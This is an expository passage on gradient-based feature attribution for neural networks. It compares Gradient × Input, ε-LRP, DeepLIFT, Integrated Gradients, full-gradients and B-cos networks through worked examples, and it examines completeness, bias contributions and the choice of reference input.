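The sigmoid, φ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), is a problem for ε-LRP because its value at zero is 0.5 rather than 0. At z = 0.01 its output is 0.5025, so the ratio φ(z)/z is about 50, while the slope is 0.25. At z = −0.01 the ratio is about −50. A small change in z that barely affects the output can therefore reverse the sign of a large multiplier, and only ε limits the multiplier's size. Ancona and colleagues found that ε-LRP failed to produce meaningful scores with sigmoids and with softplus, a smooth relative of the ReLU that is also above zero at z = 0. The scores were concentrated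 on a few features. DeepLIFT avoids this because it subtracts the reference value before dividing. With z′ = 0, its multiplier at z = 0.01 is 0.0025/0.01 = 0.25.

In a ReLU network without biases, all four gradient-based methods agree if the reference input is zero. Every unit is zero at that reference, so DeepLIFT and ε-LRP use the same factor. As the input shrinks towards zero, every weighted sum shrinks in proportion, so no unit switches on or off and the average gradient along the line equals the gradient at the input. If the methods disagree in a ReLU network, it is therefore because of biases, a nonzero reference or layers that multiply values together.

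### Flat regions and averaged gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues use a function of one variable to show what goes wrong with the gradient:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays at 1 after that. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so Gradient × Input gives 2 × 0 = 0. Yet x is the only feature, and setting it to zero would lower the output from 1 to 0. The function is *saturated* at x = 2, meaning that a small change in x no longer changes the output.

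Integrated Gradients corrects the score by averaging the slope between 0 and 2. The slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average is 1/2 and the score is 2 × 1/2 = 1. DeepLIFT gets the same result in one step. The ReLU's input goes from 1 at the reference to −1, and its output goes from 1 to 0, so the factor is (0 − 1)/(−1 − 1) = 1/2. The two weights on the path are both −1, so their product is 1 and the score is again 2 × 1/2 = 1.

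Sundararajan and colleagues credit both LRP and DeepLIFT with solving this problem. That cannot be true of ε-LRP, because it equals Gradient × Input in a ReLU network. In their example, the ReLU is off, so its relevance is zero and x receives none.

Gradient × Input makes the opposite error just past the point where a unit switches on. Shrikumar and colleagues consider the unit f(x) = ReLU(x − 10). At x = 9.9, the output and the score are both zero. At x = 10.1, the output is 0.1, but the slope is now 1, so Gradient × Input gives 10.1. DeepLIFT gives 10.1 × (0.1/10.1) = 0.1, and so does Integrated Gradients, because the slope is 1 on only about the last hundredth of the line from 0 to 10.1.

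With two features, the zero is less clearly a mistake. Let f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), with both features equal to 1. The output is 1, and removing either feature alone leaves it at 1 because the other is enough. Gradient × Input gives (0, 0), which matches the two removal effects. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT both give (1/2, 1/2), which sums to the effect of removing both features together. Someone asking whether removing x₁ alone would change the prediction could reasonably prefer the zeros, but the zeros would be a misleading account of where the output came from.

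Saturation also affects the last step of many classifiers, where a sigmoid turns a score into a probability. If the output is the sigmoid of x₁ + x₂ and both features are 100, the sigmoid's slope is practically zero, and so are the Gradient × Input scores. DeepLIFT still gives each feature a score of 0.25. But if x₂ is 0, it gives x₁ a score of 0.5, even though x₁ adds 100 to the sum in both cases. In their 2016 paper, Shrikumar and colleagues therefore recommend explaining the sum that goes into the sigmoid.

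How often flat regions matter in trained networks depends on the task. The same paper describes a network trained to recognise DNA sequences containing two patterns, GATA and CAGATG. In the plotted example, Gradient × Input missed GATA and DeepLIFT found both. But Shrikumar and colleagues found in 2017 that Integrated Gradients did about as well as Gradient × Input on handwritten digits, and concluded that saturation was not common there.

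### Where DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients part company

DeepLIFT averages the slope of each unit separately and then multiplies the averages along each path. Integrated Gradients multiplies the slopes first and averages afterwards. An average of products is generally not the product of the averages, so the two can disagree as soon as a path passes through more than one nonlinearity. Consider two ways to build the same function:

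- Network A: ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 1)
- Network B: ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − x₂)

Their outputs are equal whenever x₂ is not negative. At (3, 1) both return 1, and with a zero reference the scores are:

| Method | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |
| DeepLIFT | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
| Integrated Gradients | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |

In network B, the inner ReLU has an average slope of 2/3 and the outer one an average slope of 1, so DeepLIFT gives x₁ a score of 3 × 2/3 = 2. But on the straight line from zero to the input, both ReLUs are on together for only half the distance, so Integrated Gradients gives x₁ a score of 3 × 1/2 = 1.5. DeepLIFT's scores sum to the output in both networks, but they depend on how the function is implemented.

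Sundararajan and colleagues require *implementation invariance*, meaning that networks with identical outputs get identical scores, and object that DeepLIFT and LRP lack it. The example confirms this for DeepLIFT. The objection doesn't apply to ε-LRP in ReLU networks, because there it equals Gradient × Input, which depends only on the function the network computes.

In most of the networks that Ancona and colleagues tested, DeepLIFT closely approximated Integrated Gradients with much less computation. Their paper does not prove that the two methods coincide when the input differs only slightly from the reference, although Sarpong and Commey credit them with that proof. Such a result would add little, because for a smooth function the average slopes that these methods use as multipliers all approach the ordinary slope as the difference shrinks.

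The gap is more serious when a network multiplies features together, as Ancona and colleagues show with

f = ReLU(x₁ − 1) × ReLU(x₂).

At (2, 1) both ReLUs return 1 and the output is 1. The modified chain rule has no special factor for multiplication, so it uses the ordinary gradient, which for each term is the value of the other. DeepLIFT then gives x₁ a score of 2 × 1/2 × 1 = 1 and x₂ a score of 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. The total is 2, twice the output, because each term receives credit as if the other had always been at its final value, although both started from zero.

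Integrated Gradients accounts for both terms along the line from the baseline to the input. Halfway along, the first ReLU is still off. The average gradient is 3/8 for x₁ and 1/4 for x₂. Multiplying these by the inputs gives 0.75 and 0.25, which sum to 1. Plain Gradient × Input gives 2 and 1.

DeepLIFT can avoid this failure, though. Shrikumar and colleagues had already given a rule for products in 2016, in which each term's multiplier is the midpoint between the other term's reference and actual values. Here both multipliers are 0.5, so both scores become 0.5. Their sum is now correct, but the split still differs from that of Integrated Gradients.

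Many networks multiply signals together. LSTMs, recurrent networks used for text and other sequences, multiply their signals by gates that control what they remember. Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT without a product rule gave no meaningful results on LSTMs. The attention layers of transformers also multiply signals, and LRP needs separate rules for these multiplications.

Integrated Gradients has its own weakness, which is that it can give a score of zero to a feature that affects the output. Take f = min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), with a zero reference. The output is 1, and removing either feature would lower it to 0. But x₁ is the smaller of the two all along the straight line from the reference to the input, so the gradient for x₂ is always zero and Integrated Gradients gives (1, 0). Shrikumar and colleagues regard this as misleading and note that Gradient × Input and the Rescale rule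 give the same scores. Their alternative, the RevealCancel rule, treats the positive and negative parts of a unit's input separately and gives (0.5, 0.5). This rule doesn't fit the table above, because a single unit can have two different factors.

Shapley values give the same even split. They average the effect of switching a feature from its reference value to its actual value over every possible order of switching the features. Sundararajan and colleagues think preferring one result over the other is somewhat subjective. Both split a total of 1, so neither can show that each feature was indispensable, which would require scores of 1 and 1.

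### Does every reasonable method reduce to the product?

Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove a much more general connection. Instead of comparing particular methods, they ask what any attribution method must look like if it meets four conditions:

- **Completeness:** the scores sum to f(x) − f(x′).
- **Sensitivity:** a feature that never affects the output always gets a score of zero.
- **Linearity:** if a model is a weighted sum of two others, so are its scores.
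- **Lipschitz continuity:** if the outputs of two models never differ by more than some amount, their scores at x differ by at most L times that amount, where L is a fixed number for each x.

The argument begins with a Taylor expansion of the model around some point x₀. This writes f as a constant, plus a linear part whose weights are the gradient at x₀, plus a remainder R that contains all the curvature. By linearity, the scores of f are the sum of the scores of these three pieces. The constant depends on no feature, so its scores are zero. Each term of the linear part depends on one feature only. Sensitivity gives zero to all the others, and completeness then gives that feature the whole change in the term. The result is exact:

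scores of f = gradient at x₀ × (x − x′) + scores of R.

If x₀ is the input itself and the reference is zero, the first term is Gradient × Input. The second term is limited by Lipschitz continuity, with constant L. When all d features lie between 0 and 1, the theorem bounds the length of the vector of remainder scores by L·d·M/2, where M is the model's largest curvature, or the fastest rate at which its gradient can change. A linear model has M = 0, so every such method gives exactly Gradient × Input.

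Only for nearly linear models does the theorem support the claim that all reasonable methods are close to Gradient × Input. The point x₀ is arbitrary, so the same bound holds if the gradient is taken at the reference input, or at any other point between 0 and 1, instead of at x. The bound can be tight only if all these gradients give nearly the same product, and then the choice of method hardly matters.

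The bound also excludes Integrated Gradients, which is complete, sensitive and linear but not Lipschitz continuous in this sense. The model sin(n²(x₁ − x₂))/n, at the input (1, 1) with a zero reference, is a counterexample. Its output never exceeds 1/n in size, so for large n it is almost the same as a model that always returns zero. But its gradient is (n, −n) everywhere on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so its Integrated Gradients scores are also (n, −n). As n increases, these scores grow without limit while the model's output approaches zero, so no fixed L satisfies the condition. Shapley values do satisfy it, because they use only differences between outputs. For Integrated Gradients, one can bound the distance from the product directly. The gradient changes by at most M times the distance travelled, and averaging over the line gives a bound of M√d/2.

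With many features, Gradient × Input can make large errors even when the curvature is very small. For example, let f be the average of the squared features, (x₁² + … + x_d²)/d. Every feature equals 1, and the reference is zero. The curvature is 2/d, or 0.0002 for 10,000 features. Completeness, sensitivity and linearity together require a score of 1/d for each feature. The gradient for each feature is 2/d, so Gradient × Input gives every feature twice its correct score.

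The theorem is consistent with this because its bound is loose. L can't be smaller than 2/√d, because a model that returns 1 at the input and −1 at the reference must have scores that sum to 2, however they are distributed. The bound is therefore at least M√d, which is 0.02 here. The Gradient × Input vector has the same length, so the theorem alone could not rule out that the correct scores were all zero.

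The bound becomes infinite for ReLU networks, because a ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 at the point where it switches on. A smooth curve that makes the same transition over a width of 0.01 must reach a curvature of at least 100, and over a width of 0.0001, at least 10,000. Taimeskhanov and Garreau extend their result to ReLU networks by smoothing the network and then reducing the smoothing to zero. The scores may well converge, as they argue, but M and the bound both grow without limit as the smoothing shrinks.

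They suggest that known faults of Gradient × Input, such as tending to act like an edge detector, might carry over to every method that meets the conditions. The theorem doesn't support this for networks with kinks. The saturation example, rescaled to fit between 0 and 1, is f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − 2x). At x = 1, every complete method with a zero reference must give x a score of 1, but Gradient × Input gives it 0.

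## When do the scores add up to the model's output?

For the two-unit network at (4, 1), the Gradient × Input scores of 8 and −1 add up to the output of 7. For the average of squared features, the scores add up to twice the output. The sums differ because the two functions respond differently when all their inputs are multiplied by the same factor.

### Euler's relation

A function is *homogeneous of degree n* if multiplying every input by a positive number k multiplies the output by kⁿ:

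f(kx) = kⁿ f(x) for every k > 0.

For example, x₁ + x₂ has degree 1 and x₁x₂ has degree 2. Differentiate both sides with respect to k. On the left, each input kx_i grows at the rate x_i, so the chain rule gives the sum of x_i times the gradient at kx. On the right, the derivative is n kⁿ⁻¹ f(x). Setting k to 1 gives *Euler's relation*:

Σ_i x_i ∂f/∂x_i = n f(x).

The left side is the sum of the Gradient × Input scores. For x₁x₂ at (3, 2), the output is 6 and the gradient is (2, 3), so both scores are 6 and their sum is 12, twice the output. If the degree is 0, the scores sum to zero whatever the output is. Normalisation layers in transformers have roughly this effect on the scores.

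A ReLU network without biases has degree 1. Multiplying the input by a positive number k multiplies every weighted sum in the first layer by k. Since ReLU(kz) = k ReLU(z), the values passed to the next layer are also multiplied by k, and the same holds for each later layer up to the output. The Gradient × Input scores of such a network therefore sum to its output. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2021) shows that average pooling, max-pooling and leaky versions of the ReLU scale in the same way. The softmax, which turns class scores into probabilities, does not scale this way, so the result applies to the class score, not the probability.

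Hesse and colleagues also extend the link with Integrated Gradients to other degrees. The gradient of a function of degree n has degree n − 1, so at the point αx on the line from zero to x it is αⁿ⁻¹ times the gradient at x. Averaging αⁿ⁻¹ over the line gives 1/n, and so

IG_i = (1/n) x_i ∂f/∂x_i.

For x₁x₂ at (3, 2), this gives each feature 3 instead of 6. For a ReLU network without biases, n is 1, so the two methods agree.

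### What the biases contribute

Biases break the scaling because they stay the same when the input grows. But if the biases grow by the factor k as well, every weighted sum grows by k again. Euler's relation with degree 1 therefore holds for the features and biases taken together, which gives the decomposition of Srinivas and Fleuret:

f(x) = Σ_i x_i ∂f/∂x_i + Σ_j b_j ∂f/∂b_j.

The first sum adds up the Gradient × Input scores. The second adds up the bias scores, which are computed the same way, by multiplying each bias by the output's sensitivity to it. Srinivas and Fleuret call the gradient together with the bias scores the network's *full-gradients*.

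If the first unit of the two-unit network has a bias of −3, then h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ − 3). At (4, 1) its weighted sum is 8 − 1 − 3 = 4, and the second unit is still off, so the output is 4. The gradient is still (2, −1) and the scores are still (8, −1), which sum to 7. Adding the bias's score of −3 gives the output, 4. The total score for the biases is the output minus the sum of the Gradient × Input scores.

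The feature scores would also stay at (8, −1) if the bias were −6.9, although the output would be only 0.1. At a bias of −7.1, the unit switches off and both scores drop to zero. A bias affects Gradient × Input scores only by switching units on or off.

Integrated Gradients does include the bias, by spreading it over the features. At a fraction α of the way from (0, 0) to (4, 1), the weighted sum at h₁ is 7α − 3, so the unit is on for the last 4/7 of the way. The scores are therefore 4/7 of the Gradient × Input scores (8, −1), or about (4.57, −0.57), and they sum to 4. In effect, the bias of −3 is split into −3.43 for x₁ and +0.43 for x₂.

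With a bias of +3 instead, the first unit would be on along the whole line, the output would be 10, and Integrated Gradients would give (8, −1), the same as Gradient × Input. These scores are complete because they sum to 7, which is the output of 10 minus the output of 3 at zero. So Integrated Gradients includes a bias's effect in the feature scores only if the bias changes which units are on along the line.

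Some biases are hard to spot because they are not stored as bias parameters. Batch normalisation, which is common in image networks, replaces a weighted sum z with γ(z − μ)/σ + β, where γ and β are learned parameters, and μ and σ are a mean and a standard deviation that the network stores during training. This equals (γ/σ)z plus a constant, β − γμ/σ. With γ = 1, μ = 5, σ = 2 and β = 0.1, the constant is 0.1 − 2.5 = −2.4, mostly because of the stored mean. Srinivas and Fleuret observe that these implicit biases are often much larger than the explicit ones in practical networks.

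The biases can also decide the prediction. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (Böhle, Singh and colleagues, 2023) trained small image classifiers with different kinds of normalisation and compared the bias scores of the two leading classes. With batch normalisation, the biases accounted for most of the gap between the two classes, so a map of the feature scores alone would have left out most of the reason for the network's choice. With layer normalisation the biases did not seem decisive, and with a third kind they favoured the runner-up.

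For activation functions other than the ReLU, Srinivas and Fleuret treat the difference between the function's output and its slope times its input as another implicit bias. This makes the decomposition exact for any network, but it may still not answer the user's question. In the saturated example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, full-gradients give the outer bias a score of 1 and the inner bias and x a score of 0. These scores describe the flat region correctly but, like Gradient × Input, give x no credit.

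Each bias score in a convolutional network belongs to a position in the image, so Srinivas and Fleuret can display the scores as maps. To make their *FullGrad* map, they take the absolute values of the Gradient × Input map and of each channel's bias map, rescale each map, and add them all up. In one test, they blacked out the pixels with the lowest scores, and the output changed less when they chose the pixels with FullGrad than with any of the four methods they compared it with. Those four did not include Gradient × Input, so the test does not show how much the bias maps helped. The result also cannot be explained by the scores adding up to the output, because the FullGrad map no longer does so after the absolute values and rescaling.

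### Can one score per feature be both complete and locally constant?

The gradient is constant within a linear region, but Gradient × Input is not. Srinivas and Fleuret argue that, in a network with biases, no map with one score per feature can be both constant within a region and complete.

They use a broad definition of completeness: there must be some fixed formula that recovers the output from the scores and the input. Adding up the scores is one such formula. Their other condition, *weak dependence*, is that within a linear region the scores depend only on that region's weights and bias. The proof goes as follows:

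1. In one region, a network with D features is a linear model w·x + b, which has D + 1 parameters.
2. A weakly dependent map turns these D + 1 numbers into D scores, so two different linear models must share the same scores.
3. The recovery formula receives the same scores and the same x for both models, so it returns the same output for both at every x in the region.
4. Two linear models with the same output throughout an open region have the same weights and bias, which contradicts step 2.

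Step 2 has a gap, because two numbers can be packed into one without losing anything. Alternating their digits, for example, turns a weight of 1.2 and a bias of 3.4 into 13.24. A formula could unpack them again, so this map would meet both conditions as written, but it would be useless as an explanation. The step becomes valid if the scores have to change continuously with the weights and the bias, because no continuous map from D + 1 dimensions to D can keep all points distinct. The result therefore holds with this extra condition, which is a reasonable one for a score.

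If completeness has its usual meaning, that the scores sum to the output, then scores that are constant within a region cannot be complete, because their sum is constant while the output varies. This holds with or without biases. Under the broader definition, Srinivas and Fleuret note an exception for bias-free networks, where the gradient is constant within each region and also complete, because w·x recovers the output.

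They illustrate the conflict with a function that equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both features are at most 1, 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1, and 0 otherwise. Integrated Gradients from zero gives (2.5, 3.5) at (1.5, 1.5), (4, 4) at (2, 2) and (10, 6) at (4, 4). The ranking of the features reverses between the first and last points, even though all three points are in the region where the gradient is (3, 1).

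The example is flawed, because the function jumps at the edges of its regions and no ReLU network can do that. The jumps also stop Integrated Gradients from being complete: at (4, 2) its scores are 7 and 2.5, which sum to 9.5, while the output is 14. The reversal itself is real, though. It also occurs for f = 2x₂ + 3 ReLU(x₁ − 1), which has no jumps:

| Input | Output | Gradient × Input | Integrated Gradients |
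|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 7 | (6, 4) | (3, 4) |
| (3, 3) | 12 | (9, 6) | (6, 6) |
| (4, 4) | 17 | (12, 8) | (9, 8) |

Srinivas and Fleuret call this kind of reversal counter-intuitive because the output is always more sensitive to x₁, but sensitivity is the wrong standard for contributions. The features in this function do not interact, so the Integrated Gradients scores are exactly what each one adds. At (2, 2), removing x₁ lowers the output by 3 and removing x₂ lowers it by 4. Gradient × Input keeps the ranking steady only by crediting x₁ as if it raised the output from 0 onward, when it does so only from 1 onward. As a result, its scores add up to 3 more than the output every time. The impossibility result is best read as a formal version of the distinction between sensitivity and contribution.

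### Networks built to make the sum exact

If biases keep the scores from adding up to the model's output, one can build networks without them. Hesse and colleagues removed the bias from every layer of three image classifiers and trained them on ImageNet, about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images for which the correct category is among the network's five best guesses. The last two columns give the average relative difference between Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients.

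| Network | Top-5 accuracy with biases | Top-5 accuracy without | Difference with biases | Difference without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 (variant) | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

The small differences that remain come from approximating the integral. In the ordinary networks, the two methods give almost unrelated numbers, so biases have a large effect in practice. Hesse and colleagues call the loss of accuracy marginal, which is fair for VGG16, but the ResNet's error rate rose by about a fifth, from 7.44% to 8.88%.

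The main benefit is speed. Integrated Gradients needed about 128 gradient evaluations per image to converge, while Gradient × Input on a bias-free network needs one. This matters most when the scores are part of training, for instance to penalise a network for relying on features it should ignore. Hesse and colleagues tried such a penalty on a medical survey, predicting who would be alive ten years later. Gradient × Input on a bias-free network beat the other methods that use one gradient. Expected Gradients, which averages over many reference inputs, needed about 32 of them to match it and did slightly better with more. With 32, a training step on a ResNet-50 took about 130 times as long.

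In a network without biases, lowering an image's contrast by multiplying its pixel values by 0.3 also multiplies every class score by 0.3, so the ranking of the classes stays the same. Hesse and colleagues found that lowering the contrast didn't affect the bias-free AlexNet's accuracy, while it sharply reduced the ordinary one's. But the bias-free network returns zero for every class when the input is zero, so it can't have a default guess.

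An exact sum does not make the multipliers easy to interpret. Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024) point out in *B-cosification* that the weights a bias-free ReLU network applies to an image often mean little to a person. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022) designed *B-cos Networks* to fix this. A B-cos unit replaces the weighted sum w·x with

(ŵ·x) × |cos(x, w)|^(B−1).

Here ŵ is w scaled to length 1, cos(x, w) is the cosine of the angle between the input and the weights, and B is a constant, usually 2. For B = 2, ŵ = (1, 0) and x = (4, 3), ŵ·x is 4 and the cosine is 0.8, so the output is 3.2. A unit's output is at most the length of its input, which is 5 here, and it reaches that limit only if the weights point in the same direction as the input. Training the network to give high scores to the correct class therefore pushes the weights towards patterns that are typical of that class.

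The cosine factor can be counted as part of the weights. In the example, the effective weights are 0.8 × (1, 0) = (0.8, 0), and multiplying them by the input gives contributions of (3.2, 0). Multiplying the effective weights of all the layers gives a single matrix W(x), and since there are no biases, the output is exactly W(x)x. Böhle and colleagues display the weights for a class as an image, which resembles the object. *B-cos GNNs (2026)*, which applies the design to networks that process graphs, also distinguishes it from a ReLU network, which allows a similar rewriting but whose weights have no such interpretation.

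Böhle and colleagues' 2023 paper gives the accuracy cost on ImageNet, here as the share of images for which the network's first guess is correct. It reports the ordinary networks as differences from the B-cos versions, which give these figures:

| Network | Ordinary | Ordinary, trained without biases | B-cos |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 70.4% | 69.6% | 69.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 73.5% | 75.9% |
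| ResNet-101 | 77.4% | 70.1% | 76.3% |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1% | 71.4% | 76.6% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 77.6% | 75.0% | 75.6% |

The B-cos networks lose at most two points here. The middle column is more surprising. An ordinary ResNet-101 lost over seven points when its biases were removed, much more than Hesse and colleagues' results would suggest. This is probably because ordinary ResNets rely on batch normalisation, whose constants also had to be removed, while the ResNet variant that Hesse and colleagues used was designed to train without it.

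Some newer designs lose more accuracy. ConvNeXt-Tiny fell from 82.5% to 77.5%, and the smallest vision transformer from 70.3% to 60.0%, although the largest lost only 0.7 points. The transformers' scores also don't add up exactly to the output, because these models add a learned code for each position to the input, which acts as a bias. In 2022, Böhle and colleagues reported that the extra calculations made training and use up to 60% slower.

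Later work avoids training from scratch. Arya and colleagues start from an existing network, remove its biases, raise B from 1 to 2 and continue training. This matched the accuracy of B-cos networks trained from scratch, 4.7 times faster for one convolutional network and 9 times faster for one vision transformer. They also converted CLIP, a large model that matches images with text. *B-cos LM (2025)* does the same for language models and finds that raising B has mixed effects. At B = 2.5, the best-aligned weights in a BERT model matched their inputs more closely than at lower values of B, but others matched very poorly.

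### Why an exact sum can still be divided wrongly

Completeness is a single equation, so with d features, d − 1 of the scores can be chosen freely. For example, giving every feature the same score, f(x)/d, satisfies completeness for every model. Other conditions rule out such a crude split, but sensible methods can still disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

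The B-cos unit shows how two reasonable methods can divide the same total differently. Its effective weights treat the cosine as fixed, whereas the true gradient takes into account that the cosine changes with the input. With B = 2 and ŵ = (1, 0), the output for positive x₁ is x₁²/√(x₁² + x₂²). This function has degree 1, so its Gradient × Input scores are complete too. At (4, 3):

| Feature | Effective weight × input | Gradient × Input | Removal effect |
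|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 3.2 | 4.35 | 3.2 |
| x₂ | 0 | −1.15 | −0.8 |
| Sum | 3.2 | 3.2 | 2.4 |

The effective weights give x₂ a score of zero, even though x₂ lowers the output by turning the input away from the weights. The gradient reflects this effect but overstates it.

The choice of method matters a lot in full-sized networks. Böhle and colleagues arranged nine images of different classes in a grid and measured how much of the positive score for a class fell on the correct image. For the B-cos ResNet-50, the share was 90.2% with the effective weights and 57.5% with Integrated Gradients. Both methods are complete on this network, so completeness can't explain the difference.

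Complete scores sometimes cannot predict the effect of removing each input. In the two-unit network with the bias of −3, setting x₁ to zero switches the first unit off and the second on, and the output rises from 4 to 6. Setting x₂ to zero raises it to 5. The removal effects are therefore −2 and −1. They sum to −3, while the output is +4, so no complete set of scores can match both effects. Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients both give x₁ a large positive score, although the output would be higher without it.

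Scores that describe the calculation exactly can still be hard to use if the network calculates in an odd way. Böhle and colleagues found that some of their bias-free networks had learned to make up for the missing biases by using the edges of the image, which every photograph has. The edges added a large positive amount to the score of every class, and the object in the picture then lowered the scores of the wrong classes. The maps were accurate, so they highlighted the edges instead of the object. Subtracting the average map over all classes made the object visible, as did changing the training targets so that training no longer rewarded scores far below zero for the wrong classes.

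## What does the product assume about an absent feature?

Measuring a feature's contribution means comparing the network's actual output with its output without that feature. But a network can't run with an input missing, so a reference value has to stand for the feature's absence. In Gradient × Input this value is zero, because multiplying the gradient by x_i is the same as multiplying it by x_i − 0. With a different reference value x′_i, the score would be (x_i − x′_i) times the gradient.

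A feature with a value of zero always scores zero, however large its gradient. If a bank's model rejects a loan application from someone with no savings, the lack of savings may be the main reason, but it still scores zero. Ancona and colleagues explain that the reference has to be a possible input, so nothing distinguishes a real value of zero from a missing feature. They still consider zero "reasonable, although arbitrary", because networks often return almost zero when every input is zero. But an output near zero doesn't show that a zero in any particular feature means absence.

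### A change of temperature scale

Suppose a model outputs twice the temperature in degrees Celsius. At −5 °C the output is −10, and so is the score. To rewrite the model for Fahrenheit, substitute C = (F − 32)/1.8, which gives 2C = 1.11F − 35.6. The same day is now 23 °F:

| | Celsius | Fahrenheit |
|---|---|---|
| Input | −5 | 23 |
| Gradient | 2 | 1.11 |
| Gradient × Input | −10 | +25.6 |
| Bias | 0 | −35.6 |
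| Output | −10 | −10 |

The model and the weather are the same, but the score has changed sign because the reference has changed. Both scores are correct for their own reference. The score of −10 is negative because the day, at −5 °C, is colder than the reference of 0 °C. The score of +25.6 is positive because the day is warmer than the reference of 0 °F, which is −17.8 °C, and 2 × (−5 + 17.8) = 25.6.

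The disagreement disappears if the reference is a particular temperature instead of the number zero. With a reference of 20 °C (68 °F), both versions of the model give a score of −50. The scores stay the same when one converts the input, the reference and the model together. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) call this property *affine scale invariance* in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, and argue that neither a feature's units nor its zero point should determine its score.

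Plain Gradient × Input meets half of this requirement because, as in the investment example, a change of unit alone doesn't affect it, but a change of zero point does. The gradient meets only the other half, and Integrated Gradients meets both. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) consider all methods that integrate the gradient along a single path from the reference to the input, with no feature turning back. They prove that, among these methods, only Integrated Gradients is both affine scale invariant and treats interchangeable features alike.

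*Explainable Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2024) demonstrates the property on a six-feature model of house prices in New Taipei City. Normalising the features made the inputs look quite different but left the Integrated Gradients scores identical. The property holds for a single model written in two ways. Training a new model on rescaled data often produces a different function, so the scores can differ.

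### The same network with shifted pixels

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, tested what a change of zero point does to a network that recognises handwritten digits. They trained the network on images with pixel values from 0 (the black background) to 1 (the white strokes). Then they constructed a second network for the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so that the values run from −1 to 0. The second network has the same weights, and only its first-layer biases differ. If the pixels shift by m, a unit with weights w and bias b gets the new bias b − w·m, and its weighted sum is

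w·(x + m) + b − w·m = w·x + b.

This is the same sum as before, so the two networks give the same output and the same gradient for every image. Kindermans and colleagues argue that a reliable method should therefore produce the same map for both, a requirement they call *input invariance*. These are the results for the main methods they tested:

| Method | Reference | Same map for both networks? |
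|---|---|---|
| Gradient | none | yes |
| Gradient × Input | zero | no |
| LRP | zero | no |
| Integrated Gradients | zero | no |
| Integrated Gradients | darkest pixel value | yes |
| PatternAttribution | derived from the covariance of the data | yes |

Suppose the gradient for a pixel is 3. If the pixel is in the background, its value changes from 0 to −1 and its score from 0 to −3. If it is part of a stroke, its value changes from 1 to 0 and its score from 3 to 0. The pixels that can have nonzero scores therefore switch from the strokes to the background.

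The shift can also differ from pixel to pixel, so the map can be chosen in advance. A pixel with value x and gradient g gets the score s if its shift is m = s/g − x, because then (x + m) × g = s. Kindermans and colleagues used this formula to make a hand-drawn cat appear in the explanation of a digit, limiting the shifts to 0.3 in either direction to keep the digit visible. The cat also appeared in the Integrated Gradients maps, even with the black reference, because a uniformly black image can't cancel a shift that varies across the picture. Anyone would notice a cat, but Kindermans and colleagues warn that a similar distortion in audio or text could go undetected.

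Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, objects that the comparison was unfair because the black reference moved with the pixels while the zero reference stayed fixed. Zero means black in the first network but white in the second, so the zero-reference maps for the two networks compared the digit with different images. When Tan shifted the zero reference by the same amount as the pixels, Integrated Gradients gave the same map for both networks.

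Tan also reports that shifting the reference does not help when the shift is cross-shaped instead of uniform. That can't hold for networks built as above. The second network's output at x + m equals the first network's output at x, whatever the shape of the shift m. If the reference also shifts by m, so does the whole line from the reference to the input, and the gradients along it stay the same. The failure therefore probably comes from how Tan carried out the test. By the same argument, the right reference would remove the cat.

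Tan's objection is a good defence of Integrated Gradients, because its users choose the reference. It is less useful for defending the plain product, because the product's reference is fixed and its scores therefore depend on how a programmer happened to encode the pixels. Kindermans and colleagues acknowledge that normalising the data to undo the shift would solve the problem for many of the methods, but they don't consider this a systematic solution.

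### What zero stands for in images, tables and DNA

In images with pixel values from 0 to 1, zero is black. Ancona and colleagues scaled their images to between −1 and 1, which makes zero a medium grey. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, point out that a black reference gives every black pixel a score of zero, even when the picture shows a blackbird. One remedy they list is averaging the scores from a black and a white reference. In a linear model, however, the average of w(x − 0) and w(x − 1) is w(x − 0.5), so medium grey pixels score zero instead.

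For tables of measurements, it is common to standardise each feature by subtracting its mean μ and dividing by its standard deviation σ. The gradient for the standardised feature is σ times the gradient for the original one, so the product becomes

((x − μ)/σ) × (σ × ∂f/∂x) = (x − μ) × ∂f/∂x.

When features are centred, zero stands for the average. Sundararajan and Najmi fitted a linear model to data on 442 diabetes patients to predict how far the disease would progress in a year. Its intercept, 154.15, is close to the average outcome, as expected with centred features. Body mass index has the largest coefficient, 399, yet the product would give it a score of zero for a patient whose index is average. That score is reasonable for explaining why this patient's prediction differs from the average patient's, but it would mislead a doctor who wants to know how much the patient's weight adds to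 the prediction compared with a healthy weight.

DNA needs a different code because its letters have no numerical value. Networks usually receive a *one-hot* code, which has four numbers for each position, one each for A, C, G and T, with a 1 for the letter that is present and a 0 for the other three. The product keeps the gradient for the observed letter and sets the other three scores to zero. Its reference is a position with no letter, which never occurs in the data.

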